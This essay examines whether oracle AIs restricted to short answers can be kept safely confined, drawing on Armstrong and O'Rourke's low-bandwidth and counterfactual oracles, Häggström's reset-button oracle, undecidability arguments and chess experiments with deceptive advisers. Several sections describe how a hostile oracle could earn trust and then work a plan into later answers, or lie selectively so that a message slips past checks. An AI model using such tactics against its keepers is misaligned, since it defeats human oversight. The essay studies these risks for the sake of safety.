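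An agreement among developers could give them that time. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that if researchers can cooperate on making AI friendly, they can also agree to build only oracles. Armstrong's parable partly supports this, since rivals who want the same behaviour from an oracle have a reason to work together to make it safe. But each would still gain by secretly letting its own AI act.

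Developers have since built systems that differ greatly from both designs. ChatGPT Agent, one of the systems described in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), acts on websites for its users and works in a virtual computer with its own browser and terminal. Limited network access partly confines the terminal, but OpenAI built the agent to carry out tasks itself. Under either of the 2012 proposals, the AI would only answer people's questions, and people would take every action.

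## Where critics and defenders part: whether a few bits can do harm

Critics and defenders of short answers mostly agree that a single yes-or-no answer can hardly contain a dangerous message. They disagree about what happens when people ask many questions or act on an answer without foreseeing the consequences.

### Whether short answers add up

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ messages, or about a million. An online forum contributor's argument against oracles relies on this kind of accumulation. In this scenario, a superintelligent oracle would answer correctly until people trusted it, then work the steps of its own plan into later answers. People who acted on each answer would carry out the plan without ever seeing all of it.

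Another forum user replied that people choose the questions. To receive the plan directly, somebody would have to ask whether its first digit is a one, then its second, and so on, and no sensible keeper would do that. A third user pointed out that a keeper with bad intentions might. The limit would slow such a person down but not stop them.

If the keepers are honest, the reply is strong but incomplete. An AI that truthfully answers questions with definite answers cannot add a message of its own. To send one, it must lie or wait for questions on which nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A message unrelated to the questions would match the true answers about half the time, so spelling out 20 bits would take about ten lies. Keepers who checked a random tenth of the answers would probably catch at least one lie. With 100 bits and about fifty lies, they would miss every lie only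 about once in 200 attempts. But an AI with many useful messages to choose from could pick one that needed fewer lies, so the keepers' real chances would be worse.

*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), considers a hostile oracle that may answer only yes or no and that its keepers reset after every answer. These limits make the problem especially hard for the AI, which would have to continue a message without remembering how the message began. Häggström concluded that it might in principle still smuggle out something dangerous, but that it is unclear whether this could work in practice. Much depends on how well the AI can conceal that it is answering dishonestly, so the keepers' ability to check answers matters at least as much as the number of bits they allow.

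### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design meant to prevent short answers from combining to cause harm. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values release above any other reward, and that at least one thing it could say would get it released. Under these assumptions, the oracle will say that thing if it is free to.

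In a low-bandwidth oracle, people write a list of permitted answers beforehand and leave out any that might lead to the AI's release. They could, for instance, estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only shorter ones. The strictest list contains just "yes" and "no".

The people then reward the oracle according to what happens. Suppose they ask which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle scores 1 if its choice came first, 0.75 if it came second, and so on down to 0 for last place. Some outcomes are harder to score. A funder who asks which research project will succeed could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

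The reward must be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer. Otherwise, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. An oracle that maximized only its current score would gain nothing by building trust for later use.

Short answers can still be dangerous if they come from several oracles. Suppose people trust answers of up to five bits, which allow 32 possibilities, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 is 1,024, they could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit if it got them released.

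Some questions divide easily in this way. Engineers looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 segments could ask the first oracle which of 32 stretches contains the break, then test that stretch with a current. They would then only need to ask the second oracle which segment of that stretch is broken. A safe's combination is harder to divide, because the lock does not show whether half of it is right.

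The design also depends on the oracle having an episodic goal. In the discussion under Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper*, a reader asked whether he was assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its goal, so they can in theory make that goal episodic and train the oracle accordingly. Designers can choose what to reward, but the oracle may learn a different goal. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large enough model could pursue the intended goal during training and switch to another one in use. The list of permitted answers would still restrict such an oracle, but a long series of questions would no longer be safe.

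Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Occasionally its keepers hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, they shut the oracle down without a reward before reading the answer. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it has nothing to gain by manipulating readers.

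### Steering events with one answer

Yampolskiy argued that the AI's choice between two cures could speed up progress but not change the outcome. That is true if only one of them works, but if both do, the choice may decide which one doctors use. Suppose one of the drugs damages the heart after twenty years, and neither the scientist nor the reviewing experts know this. A hostile AI that knew could do harm with a correct answer by naming that drug. Three years of tests would confirm that it cures the cancer, and the scientist might never test the other.

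This harm has a limit. A scientist who tossed a coin would have picked the harmful drug half the time anyway, so the AI has at most doubled the risk. More generally, a random pick from *N* options would match the AI's choice one time in *N*, so the AI can make an outcome at most *N* times as likely as a random pick would, provided people act on both picks in the same way. One bit can therefore at most double the risk, and five bits can multiply it by up to 32.

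The same reasoning covers a series of answers. Twenty coin tosses would reproduce the AI's twenty answers about one time in a million, so those answers can multiply a risk by about a million at most. If following random answers would lead to disaster one time in a billion, following a hostile AI's answers could raise the risk to about one in a thousand. So the keepers need lists from which a random choice would be very unlikely to cause a disaster, and the lists must be much safer for a long series than for a single question. The keepers may not know enough about the options to judge this, as the example of the two drugs shows.

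### Answers that make themselves true

Predicting which shares will perform best next week can push up their price, and predicting a bank's failure can cause it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking about outcomes that do not depend on whether anyone knows the answer. Failing that, the question should be "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best when it speaks.

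Suppose that, if the oracle says nothing, company A's shares will rise by 5 per cent, company B's by 4 per cent and company C's not at all. If being named adds half a percentage point, B would rise by only 4.5 per cent when named, which is still less than A. The oracle can earn full marks only by naming A, so the question is top answer preserving. If being named adds three points, B would rise by 7 per cent when named and beat A. The oracle could then earn full marks by naming either company, and could choose between them for its own reasons.

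Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect in a small experiment with a counterfactual oracle. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction affected a company's profit only if people saw it, in which case the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden but kept making errors when they were published, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

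An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead predict a profit of 10.5 for the same company. Publishing that prediction would raise the profit by 75%, to exactly 10.5, making the prediction perfectly accurate.

A true answer can cause trouble even when the oracle is not trying to steer anyone. The main theorem in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* concerns advice of any length that both an attacker and a defender can read, but two of the paper's smaller examples use a single bit. In one, the attacker and defender each search one of two places for a treasure, and they split it if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both, the defender's average share falls back to half.

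In the other example, the oracle privately tells the defender which of two situations is real, and the defender ends up worse off because the attacker knows the defender has an oracle. Without the oracle, the defender would decline to guess, and the attacker would respond with a move that leaves the defender 3 points. With it, the defender can safely guess. The attacker expects this and switches to a move that leaves the defender only 2.

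These results matter for questions about markets, wars and computer security, where other people respond to what the questioner knows or might know. They matter much less for a chemist choosing a compound, because the compound behaves the same way no matter what anyone knows about it.

### Whether anyone can prove a question safe

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no general procedure can tell whether an AI will do harm. They relied on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

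Their proof starts by supposing that a perfect harm checker exists. For any program, we can build a larger one that runs it and then, if it stops, does something harmful. The larger program does harm exactly when the original one stops, so the harm checker could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. A gatekeeper who watched the program for a million steps would see nothing wrong, but would not know whether the safe would stay shut.

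The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers arbitrary programs, but people who confine an AI are dealing with a particular one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and CSER replied that engineers could in principle build one that does not. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes how widely such theorems apply, and finds that Rice's theorem, the general result behind the argument, does not always settle whether a machine has a given trait.

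Melo and colleagues add that the problem becomes decidable for an AI that always stops and takes inputs of fixed size, because people could in theory test every input, although a 100-bit question has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to test in practice. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system but denies that this gives the guarantee they need, because an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and no general procedure can tell whether it will still be safe.

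A fixed list of answers avoids most of this difficulty. The keepers can examine everything the AI is able to say, so they do not have to predict what it will compute. With 32 permitted answers, they have 32 cases to consider. If the AI runs forever, a timer can release a default answer. If it rewrites itself, the list stays the same as long as the confinement holds. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter, which replaces any output that fails a test with a harmless one. They note that defining the test is the hard part.

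Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can work without a verdict on every program, as long as it has a checkable set that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. He found that a time limit makes every case decidable, but that a checker that is always right must sometimes run a program for almost the whole limit, which is far harder than reading through 32 answers.

The computability argument is therefore a weak objection to short answers. It becomes relevant again if people assemble many answers into a program and run it, because they then have to judge an unfamiliar program. For a single answer, the difficulty is predicting what will happen when people act on it. No theorem prevents the experts from discovering that one of the two drugs damages the heart, but they may not discover it in time.

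### Experiments with untrusted advice

In the chess experiments that Miller and colleagues proposed, the player receiving the advice would at first also be a program. It would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep that move or switch, so the researchers could see when the advice changed its choice. They could also vary the length of the messages and the chance that the adviser is friendly. If the player learned to ignore any adviser with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, that would be a worse sign for the use of oracles than a threshold of 20 per cent.

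They also described when an oracle could prove that it is friendly. A player opens two doors out of many and hears the oracle's advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize and another hides a small one. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do this, because nothing it could do at the second door would make up for giving away the great prize. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next piece of advice.

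The proof fails if another door hides a trap that works only when the player opens that door second, and that does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would then give away the prize to gain the player's trust. The trust-building oracle in the forum argument could succeed this way, which supports Yampolskiy's wish to keep the stakes of every question low.

Later experiments tested only parts of this. *Deception Chess* (2023), by a forum user called Zane, reports a game in which Alex, a weak amateur, played a somewhat stronger chess program with advice from three people who were better players than he was. Alex knew that some of them were lying. Zane advised him honestly, while the other two tried to make him lose.

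Alex won, but he gave one of the liars a 70 per cent chance of being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and he found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. This is mildly encouraging for people who can check an AI's answers. However, the liars had given mostly good advice to gain his trust, and the opponent collapsed before they could use it. One liar also invented a danger to discourage a strong-looking move, and later analysis showed that the danger was real.

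In a second game, the player was new to chess and the gap in skill was wider. Running out of time, he made a disastrous capture that a lying adviser had suggested, despite the honest adviser's objection, and lost. Zane never organised a third game, and two games with different players and opponents cannot show how the risk grows with the gap in skill.

There are much firmer numbers on how far a little honest advice can change a result. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two equally weak chess programs play each other while a far stronger one occasionally chose a move for White. Keren counted a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and averaged each result over a million games. Without help, White scored about 0.51. When the stronger program could choose when to intervene, one move raised the score to 0.71 and two raised it to 0.82. A typical position has about 35 legal moves,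 so naming one takes roughly five bits.

When the single expert move came at a random moment, White scored only 0.512, no real improvement. Five random interventions helped less than one well-timed move. The helper's influence came largely from choosing when to intervene, which an oracle that only answers questions cannot do. This partly supports the reply that people are safer because they choose the questions. But Keren's helper was always trying to help White. A hostile adviser might not need to time its advice so carefully, because a single blunder can lose a game even when no single good move would win it.
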